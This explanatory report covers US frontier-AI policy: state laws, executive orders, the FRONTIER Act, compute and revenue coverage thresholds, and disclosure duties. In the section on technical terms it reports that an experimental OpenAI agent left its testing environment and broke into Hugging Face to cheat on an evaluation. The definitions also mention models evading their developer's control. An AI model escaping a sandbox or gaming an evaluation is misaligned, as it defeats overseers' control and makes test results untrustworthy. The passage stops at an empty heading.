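# US Policy on AI Transparency, Safety Testing and Alignment Standards

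## How US rules for advanced AI are made, and how the debate reached this point

No federal statute sets safety duties for the developers of the most capable AI models. The binding rules come from California, New York and Illinois. At the federal level there are executive orders, companies' promises to the White House, and tests that the Commerce Department runs by agreement with developers. Members of Congress introduced several competing bills in 2026, but Congress had passed none of them by early December.

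The debate is about general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which write text and software and can carry out long tasks with little supervision. Supporters of regulation worry that someone will use such a model for a serious attack, for instance on a power grid or with a biological weapon, and that a developer will lose control of a model that acts on its own. Opponents cite competition with China. Rep. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, says this is the argument he hears against safety rules, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

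### Some technical terms

A developer trains a model by using software to process a huge amount of text and other data, repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers, called *weights*, to improve the model's output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, and can often remove its safety training with a little further training. Frontier AI laws therefore treat the theft of weights as an incident that a developer must report.

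*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. US texts mostly set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at full speed, so ten thousand of them would take about 116 days to reach the threshold. In practice it would take longer, because chips rarely run at full speed. Lawmakers like compute as a measure because a company can calculate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

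An *evaluation* is a test of a model. Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether the model can find and exploit a flaw in a server, while others measure behaviour, such as whether it does so when nobody has asked. *Alignment* is the degree to which a model does what its developer and users intend, including when nobody is watching. It is hard to measure because a model is being watched during an evaluation. According to *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026), an experimental OpenAI agent left its testing environment in July 2026 and broke into the software platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation, which would make the agent both very capable and badly aligned.

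### Transparency, testing and standards

Bills on advanced AI often combine transparency, safety testing and alignment standards, and people in the debate sometimes use the terms interchangeably. To see how they differ, suppose a developer publishes a document stating that its new model gives no meaningful help to someone who wants to grow a dangerous virus.

A transparency rule makes that sentence public, and may let a state attorney general penalise the company if the sentence is false. Finding out what the model can do requires testing. A tester might give it a set of virology problems and find that it solves 60% of them. That score isn't enough to decide whether the company should release the model. Someone must first set a standard for how much help from the model is too much, and how far safeguards such as refusals and account checks make up for it.

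A law can provide one of these without the others. If it requires only publication, the developer chooses its own tests and standard, and the state checks that the developer has told the truth about them. A government testing programme can produce excellent measurements and still leave the release decision entirely to the company. Much of the disagreement between the 2026 bills is about who should set the standard, which is easy to miss if they are all grouped together as "AI safety legislation".

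### Four kinds of instrument

American governments have used four kinds of policy instrument to govern advanced AI. They differ considerably in how binding they are and how long they are likely to last.

| Instrument | Who makes it | What it can compel | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress and the president, or a state legislature and governor | Duties on private companies, with fines or court orders behind them | A later legislature; a court that finds it unconstitutional; for a state statute, also Congress |
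| Executive order | The president | Action by federal agencies; action by companies only where a statute already grants the power | The same president or the next one, with a signature; Congress; a court |
| Voluntary agreement | A company and the government | Nothing directly | Either side |
| Technical standard | A standards body | Nothing, until a statute, regulation or contract adopts it | The body that wrote it |

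An executive order is an instruction from the president to the agencies that answer to him. It can bind a private company only through a power that Congress has already granted, so what a new order can require of companies depends on the statute behind it. Statutes usually leave detail to an agency, which writes regulations that bind companies much as the statute itself does.

Voluntary agreements have a little more force than the table shows. The Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, and a company that wants federal contracts has a reason to keep its promises. Neither gives the government a way to make a company promise anything in the first place. The latest voluntary agreement is the White House Accord, which six technology companies signed in September 2026.

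The main federal body for technical standards is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department laboratory with no general power to regulate companies. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary guidance. Such guidance starts to matter legally when a legislature orders companies to follow it or a court uses it to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

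### From the 2023 commitments to the first state laws

The present debate starts in July 2023, when the Biden White House announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities before release, partly with outside experts. They also agreed to protect unreleased model weights, to share information about risks with each other and with the government, and to publish what their models could and could not do. Eight more companies joined that September. The commitments covered, in outline, most of what later bills would require, but there was no penalty for breaking them, and each company judged for itself whether it was keeping them.

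President Biden made part of this mandatory on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Any company training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations had to report to the Commerce Department on its training activity, who held the weights, how it protected them, and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. According to public estimates, no model released by then had reached 10^26, so Biden was aiming at the next generation. The order required companies to report only to the government, and it gave nobody the power to block a model.

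Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, ending the reporting duty less than fifteen months after it began. Commerce had proposed a regulation in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly but never finalized it. On 23 January, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, on "removing barriers" to American leadership in AI. Biden's threshold of 10^26 outlasted his order. California's legislature adopted it, and the main House bill of 2026 covers only developers who train models above it, as Broadband Breakfast noted in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

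The federal office that tests AI models survived the change of administration, but with a new name and focus. The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, housed within NIST, in November 2023. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their models before and after release. No statute had created the institute, so changing it didn't require a vote in Congress. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it to focus on what he called demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and on assessing foreign models. Testing continued under the new name. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the companies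 that have submitted models to CAISI.

With the federal duty gone, state legislatures wrote the first binding safety laws. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm and made them liable in court if they failed to. Wiener then introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, built around publication and incident reports, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December. In 2026, the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, the first state measure to require annual audits of frontier models by independent third parties, according to the legal news service Mondaq. The states acted despite federal opposition, including a proposal in Congress for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99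 to 1 in July 2025.

### The federal proposals of 2026

Federal activity picked up sharply in June 2026. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which developers may voluntarily let federal agencies examine their most advanced models before release. Two days later Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Its section on frontier models would have required public disclosure, incident reports, whistleblower protection and outside verification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would also have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. The rest of the draft dealt with the workforce, cybersecurity and research. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)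 reported that one safety group immediately complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

A bill of that breadth would have had to go through as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors broke it up. The less contested pieces moved quickly. Saxena counts eleven bills that cleared the House Science Committee in July, while Mondaq reports that the committee approved ten AI bills in one session on 25 June, most of them unanimously. The two accounts may be counting slightly different sets. None of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. They dealt with research access, security guidance, training and data rather than duties on frontier developers.

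Those duties went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July with two more members from each party. During seven weeks of taking comments on the June draft, they had narrowed its effect on state law and tightened its audit and reporting provisions, according to Capitol Releases. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", but said it still had flaws. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with part of it also going to the Science Committee, and had eleven co-sponsors by 18 November, as the law firm Crowell & Moring reported in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

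Other members proposed stronger measures. On the same day in July, Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. In September, Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar proposed banning the release of superintelligent AI and pausing advanced development until a federal safety agency exists. Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Rep. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, followed on 10 November with a bill that would require government review before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

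By then the elections of 3 November had changed who would decide. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). They read the result as a mandate on AI in particular, citing an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. That is suggestive, but the question combined AI with data centres. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, where the complaints are largely about electricity, water and land. The main reasons voters gave, according to Scripps News' *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory*, were high prices, the conflict involving Iran and government corruption. The poll shows that voters care about AI but gives little evidence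 of whether they want audits of frontier models.

On 19 November Whitesides, Moran and Rep. Don Beyer launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which they describe as the first congressional caucus devoted to AI safety. A caucus is an association of members that can't issue subpoenas or send a bill to the floor, and it must register again in each new Congress. The founders plan to endorse bills, find experts for colleagues' offices, and call in developers and officials for briefings when something goes wrong. Besides the three chairs, the caucus has 26 founding members, seven of them Republicans. Smalley, in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (2026), calls that share notable given the White House's opposition to AI regulation. Obernolte, Trahan, Lieu, Casar and Gottheimer, who have sponsored quite different bills, all joined.

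### What happens to the bills in January 2027

A Congress lasts two years. The current one, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses. Every House seat is up for election every two years, so each House is a new body that adopts its own rules on its first day. Only a third of Senate seats are up for election each time, but unfinished bills lapse there too, because the rules of both chambers carry business over only between sessions of the same Congress.

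The bills of 2026 will therefore have to start again. A sponsor can reintroduce an identical text in January, but the new bill needs its own committee referral, markup (the session in which a committee amends a bill and votes on it) and floor vote. The Science Committee's unanimous votes on the old bills will have no formal effect. Sponsors will still have the drafted text and know who was willing to sign.

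In September Obernolte still hoped to avoid this. He told Saxena's outlet that the Energy and Commerce Committee might hold a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November, and that the House could then vote in December on a single bill combining all the pieces. The committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, declined to commit to a date for a vote and said it might not come until 2027, according to Mark in *No AI regulation until next year* (2026). That is a weak source, a blog's repost of a news item. It is unconfirmed whether the hearing took place. The survey of pending bills in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), published on 26 November, does not mention one. On 24 November Obernolte still said he hoped for passage before 3 January, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

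That looks unlikely. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would let stricter state laws stand, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without him. Only one AI measure has a good chance in the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the new Congress. It concerns chip exports to China, and leaders of both parties want to attach it to the annual defence bill. There is also less time than the date suggests, because the president has ten days, Sundays excepted, to act on a bill, and if Congress adjourns for good within that time, he can block it by not signing.

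Hakeem Jeffries is due to become speaker in January and would then control what reaches the House floor. Frank Pallone is in line to replace Guthrie at Energy and Commerce, according to Keith in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (2026). Lieu, who is drafting his own testing, audit and disclosure bill, is joining the Democratic leadership as caucus chair. Wiener, who wrote both California bills, is joining the House. Jeffries had not ruled out a select panel on AI as of October, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

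A Democratic bill will still need Republican votes. Ending debate in the Senate takes 60 votes, four more than the Democrats have. Trump can also veto bills, and said after the election, "I have total veto power, so they have to come to us" (quoted in Boston 25 News, *Election 2026*, 2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member votes, that is 290 votes in the House, 31 more than the Democrats had in the 1 December count, and 67 in the Senate, 11 more than they had.

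## Which models and developers the rules cover

The state laws and the main House bills decide who has to comply based on how much computing a company used to train a model and how much money the company earns or spends. How dangerous a model is matters only afterwards, when a covered company has to assess its models for catastrophic risk.

### The coverage tests

The rules apply only to *foundation models*. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines these as models that are trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many tasks. A system that only reads X-rays is not covered, however much computing power was used to train it. A model trained only on DNA sequences is probably not covered either, although it may be more useful than a chatbot to someone designing a pathogen. Biden's order set a lower threshold for such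 models, but the state laws and the FRONTIER Act have no equivalent.

A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a *frontier developer* is a company that has trained one or started to. Developers that meet certain financial thresholds are classed as "large" and have more duties. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, use California's figures. The June draft in Congress also used California's revenue threshold, according to Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) instead combines revenue with spending.

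| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Compute threshold | Money thresholds | How the thresholds can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | Large: over $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year | A state department recommends changes every year from January 2027; the legislature decides |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | Large: same as California | A state office can recommend changes in a yearly report from January 2028; the legislature decides |
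| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | More than 10^26 operations | Large: same as California | A state agency can recommend changes in a yearly report from January 2029; the legislature decides |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Sponsors split it into separate bills | Official summary gives no figure | Large: over $500 million in revenue | Official summary gives no procedure |
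| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July 2026 text | Pending; lapses on 3 January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | Large: over $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, over 36 months. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion, over 36 months | A Commerce Department official can raise them but can't lower them |

The federal thresholds are three-year totals, so a company could reach the $50 million threshold with less than $17 million a year and the $5 billion threshold with about $1.7 billion a year. The total is recalculated on the first day of each month, so a fast-growing company would move up a tier quickly. In the states, a company whose revenue passes $500 million in March 2027 does not count as large until January 2028.

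The spending test covers development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation. It doesn't explicitly include the cost of running a finished model for customers, which can be a large part of a company's computing bill. A company near a threshold could therefore argue about which costs count.

A developer's revenue and spending include those of its affiliates, so a small AI subsidiary of a big retailer can count as a large developer. State law counts companies under common control whether the control is direct or indirect, but the FRONTIER Act mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, the Act leaves out a parent that owns the developer directly, which is probably a drafting mistake.

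New York's RAISE Act originally used a different test, covering models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced this with a revenue test, which narrowed the class of large developers. Governor Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Under the old test, a model could have dropped out of the law without becoming less capable, because the same training run gets cheaper as chips improve.

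Unlike the other texts, New York's law exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI, as well as Empire AI, a state-backed research consortium. The law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

### What counts as catastrophic risk

The three state laws define catastrophic risk in almost identical words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

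- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The laws exclude information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. They also exclude lawful federal government activity, and harm from the model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share value doesn't count as property damage.

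These limits can exclude large financial losses. If criminals used a model for 10,000 separate frauds that cost victims $2 billion in total, that would probably not count as a catastrophic risk, because there is no single incident. If a model acting alone attacked a payments company, causing $300 million in damage and reducing its market value by $20 billion, that would not count either unless the attack also injured people. The public-information exclusion is harder to apply. It clearly covers a passage that a model repeats from a textbook. But if a model combines fragments from forty papers into a working laboratory protocol, arguably nothing "substantially similar" to the protocol is public, even though every fragment is.

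The FRONTIER Act keeps the figures and the exclusions but adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons. Under state law, a cyberattack counts only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The federal bill would also cover a model that helps a team of human hackers write destructive software.

The bill also replaces "expert-level" help with help that is "not publicly available". This covers even fairly basic help if people can't get it elsewhere. But it might let a developer argue that its model adds no risk because a rival's free chatbot already gives the same help. The exclusion for public information doesn't allow that argument, because it doesn't count what other foundation models provide. The definition of weapons assistance has no such qualification, so a regulator or court would have to decide how to reconcile the two provisions.

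All four texts define "catastrophic risk" in terms of *frontier* models, so a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations falls outside the definition, whatever it can do. California makes one exception in its whistleblower provisions, which refer to foundation models generally. They protect a frontier developer's employees who handle safety risks when they report a danger from one of its smaller models. The California Legislature also acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that it may then need to legislate again.

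### Estimating training compute

A developer can estimate training compute with a rule of thumb that Kaplan and colleagues popularised in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020):

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights. Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

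Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

This is 4% below the threshold. If the developer stopped here, the model wouldn't be a frontier model.

Developers usually continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. All four texts count the computing used for this, for fine-tuning and for other significant modifications. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter per token, and learning from it takes about six. At eight operations in total, the remaining 4 × 10^24 operations would cover about 1.25 trillion tokens. If an average attempt is 10,000 tokens long, the model crosses the threshold after 125 million attempts, which add only about 4% to the computing already done.

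The result depends on choices that the definitions leave open. They don't mention failed runs, small experiments, or the computing another model uses to write training data. If a developer counts only the learning and not the generation of attempts, it can use 1.67 trillion tokens before it reaches the threshold. A developer close to the threshold might well choose the more convenient method. The rule of thumb is only accurate to within several percent, which is more than the gap in this example.

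The design of the model matters even more. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only part of the network, so the formula uses only the parameters active for each token. If our model activates a tenth of its parameters, the first run takes 9.6 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. Two models with 400 billion parameters can therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

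In California and New York, a developer qualifies as a frontier developer when it starts training if it intends to use enough computing power. A company that plans both stages of our example from the outset therefore qualifies on the first day. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act also cover a developer that has only started training, but they don't mention intent. A company that originally planned only the first stage could still cross the computing threshold a year later, when it updates the model.

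### One company under California law and the federal bill

Suppose a start-up has trained a model above the threshold. Over the past 36 months it has earned $60 million and spent $1.2 billion on AI development.

In California, this company is an ordinary frontier developer. Even if it earned all the revenue last year, that would be only 12% of the $500 million needed to be "large". Under the FRONTIER Act, the company is large because it passes both tests, but it is far from very large.

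| Duty | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Report when it releases a model | Basic facts, such as release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | Similar facts, plus assessments of catastrophic risk and their results |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Hire an outside auditor to check that it follows the framework | No | Every year |
| Hire a licensed organization to judge whether its safeguards are adequate | No | No; only very large developers must |
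| Send government a summary of risks from internal use | No | Every three months, unless it agrees another schedule |
| Register and pay a fee | No | Yes |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty for breaking these rules | None | $1 million per violation per day |

As the last row shows, California's civil penalties for breaking the publication and reporting rules apply only to large developers. The start-up is legally required to report an incident, but if it doesn't, the Attorney General could fine it only under another statute. New York limits its penalties in the same way.

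So the federal bill is much stricter for this company, by design. AI start-ups can spend billions of dollars of investors' money before they sell much, so a spending test covers them at about the time they start training very large models, when their annual revenue is still too low to meet a revenue test.

The bill's stricter duties apply only to developers that meet both its revenue and spending tests. A laboratory that raises $5 billion, spends it all on training and has no revenue would count as an ordinary frontier developer. If it also releases nothing, it never has to publish a report. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but it would not need a framework or an auditor. It is hard to see why having no customers should exempt a company from these duties.

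A developer could also count as large in California but not under the FRONTIER Act. One example would be a profitable software company with $600 million in annual revenue that trains a single model using more than 10^26 operations and spends $500 million on AI over three years.

The sponsors originally proposed something closer to California's approach. The June draft would have required every developer with more than $500 million in revenue to hire a licensed organization to audit compliance and assess adequacy. In July they split these tasks, so that more companies would need an ordinary audit but only those in the very large tier would need the licensed assessment. Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* explains that developers in each tier also have all the duties of the tiers below it.

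### Three hard cases

Suppose company A trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and publishes its weights. Company B downloads them and uses 10^22 operations to fine-tune the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The new version is still a frontier model, because the original training run counts towards its total. But B is probably not a frontier developer. California and New York require that the person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to reach the threshold, and B has used a tiny fraction of that. The wording in Illinois and in the FRONTIER Act is less clear, but the same reading seems more natural there too.

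This leaves A responsible for anticipating what people like B will do. The FRONTIER Act treats releasing weights as an example of a substantial modification, which would require a new transparency report. The report is useful before A publishes the weights, but A can't take them back afterwards. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have directly covered fine-tuners who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

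If company A trains a model using 9 × 10^25 operations and company B adds 2 × 10^25, the finished model passes the threshold, although neither company used enough computing to reach it alone. On the most natural reading of California's definition, the model is a frontier model, but neither company is a frontier developer.

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". A student with 30 billion parameters and 5 trillion training tokens takes about 9 × 10^23 operations to train, less than 1% of the threshold. The teacher's computing probably doesn't count toward this total, because the student is a new model rather than a modification of the teacher. If it doesn't count, the student falls outside the rules even if the same company trained both models. A frontier developer could then publish a full report on its flagship model without publishing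 one on the cheaper distilled version that most customers use.

Distillation can transfer a lot of ability. In its 2025 paper on R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek tested two ways of improving an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Applying reinforcement learning directly brought the model's score on a hard mathematics competition to 47%, while training it on R1's outputs brought the score to 72.6%. The ability to help with a weapon may transfer less well than mathematical ability, for instance if the teacher model refuses to give such help. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, but the amended act has no such provision.

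A company that uses a model only internally doesn't have to publish a transparency report on it, because all four texts define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, with an exception for outsiders who mainly develop or evaluate it. But the company became a frontier developer when it started training, so it still has to report critical safety incidents. If it is large, its framework must address internal use, and it must regularly send the government summaries of its assessments. The licensed assessments in the FRONTIER Act would also cover internal use.

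The federal bill defines a foundation model as one "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", so a company might argue that a purely internal model doesn't qualify. This would probably fail, since American courts interpret interstate commerce broadly and other parts of the bill explicitly mention internal use. The argument is slightly stronger for a model that the company has trained and stored but not yet used.

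### The dispute over compute thresholds

Most of the difficulties above come from using compute and money as stand-ins for danger. The reasons for using them are largely practical. A company knows its training compute in advance, and outsiders can estimate it roughly from the company's chips and electricity use. When California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, whether the test is simple, and whether someone other than the developer can verify it. Compute meets the first two criteria well and the third reasonably well. A compute threshold also exempts nearly all universities and small companies.

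The main objection to the threshold is that developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less computing. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months). If this trend has continued since Biden's order introduced the threshold in October 2023, a model that needed 10^26 operations then would need about 3.7 × 10^24 now. The ends of the interval give 5 × 10^23 and 1.5 × 10^25, both well below the threshold.

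That calculation extends an old trend and calls for caution. The estimate concerns how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to whether they can help with a cyberattack. Gundlach and colleagues re-examined the same period in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) and found that most of the gain they could explain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over older designs grows with scale, and they concluded that progress for small models had been much slower than people assumed. This supports the case for compute thresholds, since it suggests that small developers catch up more slowly than the headline figure implies.

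Still, some models trained with less compute do catch up with the leading ones. DeepSeek's R1 started from a model with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the rule of thumb. In January 2025 the company reported that R1's results on mathematics and coding tests were comparable to those of OpenAI's o1, then among the leading models. R1 was far below the 10^26 threshold, and its base model was also below 10^25, the EU's threshold for its strictest model rules. Training compute also leaves out the extra computing a model can use while it works on a problem, which can improve its answers considerably.

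Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), defend compute as an initial filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, but say it shouldn't determine which safeguards a model needs. Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly, and that current thresholds are likely to fail. Heim and Koessler seem right about the models trained with the most compute, where a new dangerous ability is likely to appear first, so a threshold can give the government early warning. Hooker's objection becomes stronger a year or two later, when models trained with less compute can do the same thing and the rules don't cover them.

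This makes the adjustment rule in the FRONTIER Act rather strange. The Commerce Department must review the thresholds at least every two years and set them to cover only the developers who present catastrophic risk. It must take better algorithms into account, yet it may only raise the thresholds. Raising them makes sense if cheaper chips bring unremarkable models above 10^26. But better algorithms make models below the threshold more dangerous, and only Congress could lower it in response. California's system is also slow, but it can adjust in either direction. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation and replaced it with yearly recommendations to the legislature.

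Thresholds based on company size are meant to spare smaller companies the cost of audits and safety teams. California's legislators wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Revenue is also easy to check against a company's accounts. But it has little to do with how dangerous a company's model is, and a revenue test can miss a laboratory that has a dangerous model but no customers. Development spending is a better guide because it rises with the scale of the research. If the FRONTIER Act set a $1 billion spending threshold for large developers and dropped the revenue test, it would close that gap without affecting many small companies.

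A capability threshold would apply to any model that can do certain dangerous things, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in secure software. It would apply regardless of the developer's wealth or training methods, so developers couldn't avoid it by using distillation or better algorithms. Executive Order 14409 uses this approach for its voluntary reviews, with a classified test for "covered frontier models". The approach has a serious drawback as a basis for legal duties, because nobody knows whether the law applies until someone has trained and tested the model. Every developer that might be covered would have to run the tests, including many that would turn out to be exempt. A developer could also get the wrong answer by testing badly, and would have a financial reason not to test thoroughly.

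The state laws and the FRONTIER Act avoid part of this problem by using compute and money to determine which companies must write a framework. The framework must then set out the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Companies can tell whether they are covered, but they also choose the capability thresholds themselves, subject in the federal bill to minimum requirements from the Commerce Department.

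## What developers must publish

Frontier AI laws deal with three kinds of disclosure. Suppose again that a developer claims its new model gives no meaningful help to someone who wants to grow a dangerous virus. In its *frontier AI framework*, written in advance, the developer should explain how it decides how much help is too much and what it does when a model exceeds that limit. Its *transparency report*, published on release, gives the results for this model. In its *confidential filing*, the developer tells the government about risks from the models its own staff use, which may be months ahead of anything on sale.

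### The framework

Only large developers have to publish a framework, and California's SB 53 lists ten subjects it must cover. The company must describe how it sets capability thresholds and tests models against them, what safeguards it applies, and how the results affect its decision to release a model or use it extensively in-house. It must also cover outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights, incident response, internal governance, recognised standards and its process for updating the framework. Finally, it must address risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

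SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, but lets the developer decide what that approach is. A developer could probably comply by writing that it hires outside evaluators when it thinks they would be useful. But the law also requires the developer to follow its own framework, so a specific promise becomes enforceable once the developer publishes it.

The July House text of the FRONTIER Act has a similar list but goes further by creating minimum requirements for frameworks. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set them and would review them every year. Large developers would have to publish their frameworks within a year of enactment or within 90 days of becoming large, whichever is later. The minimum requirements could matter a lot because the bill's own list has no separate entry for applying safeguards. The list mentions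 reviewing "such mitigation" without having properly introduced any, which looks like a drafting slip.

Under both texts, a company must review its framework every year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. Neither text prevents a company from weakening its framework. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI added a provision saying it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A company that relaxed its requirements under such a provision would still be complying with its framework, and a company that added one today would only have to publish a justification.

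### The transparency report

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. In California, every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps they took under the framework. Developers can put this information in a *system card*, the technical document that many already publish with a model.

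The FRONTIER Act appears to extend the risk section to every frontier developer, but it requires assessments made under "the frontier AI framework at issue", and smaller frontier developers don't need a framework. A developer without one could probably leave the section empty. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the model's capabilities among the report's contents, but the bill has no such item. A company would have to publish how well its model writes software, or how long the model can work unattended, only if that were part of a risk assessment.

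The deadline fixes a problem with voluntary reporting. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 as an "experimental" model and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Under the current laws, calling a model experimental wouldn't excuse a delay if the company offered it to the general public. OpenAI's argument could still work if training the model took less computing power than the threshold.

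The federal bill also lets developers delay publishing reports on deployments that are confidential for security or national security reasons. The developer sends its report to the Under Secretary and publishes it only when it first releases the model without those restrictions. This makes sense for a model built for an intelligence agency. But it could also cover a cyber model that fifty companies use under confidentiality agreements for six months, and the public would not see a safety report during that time.

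### What only the government sees

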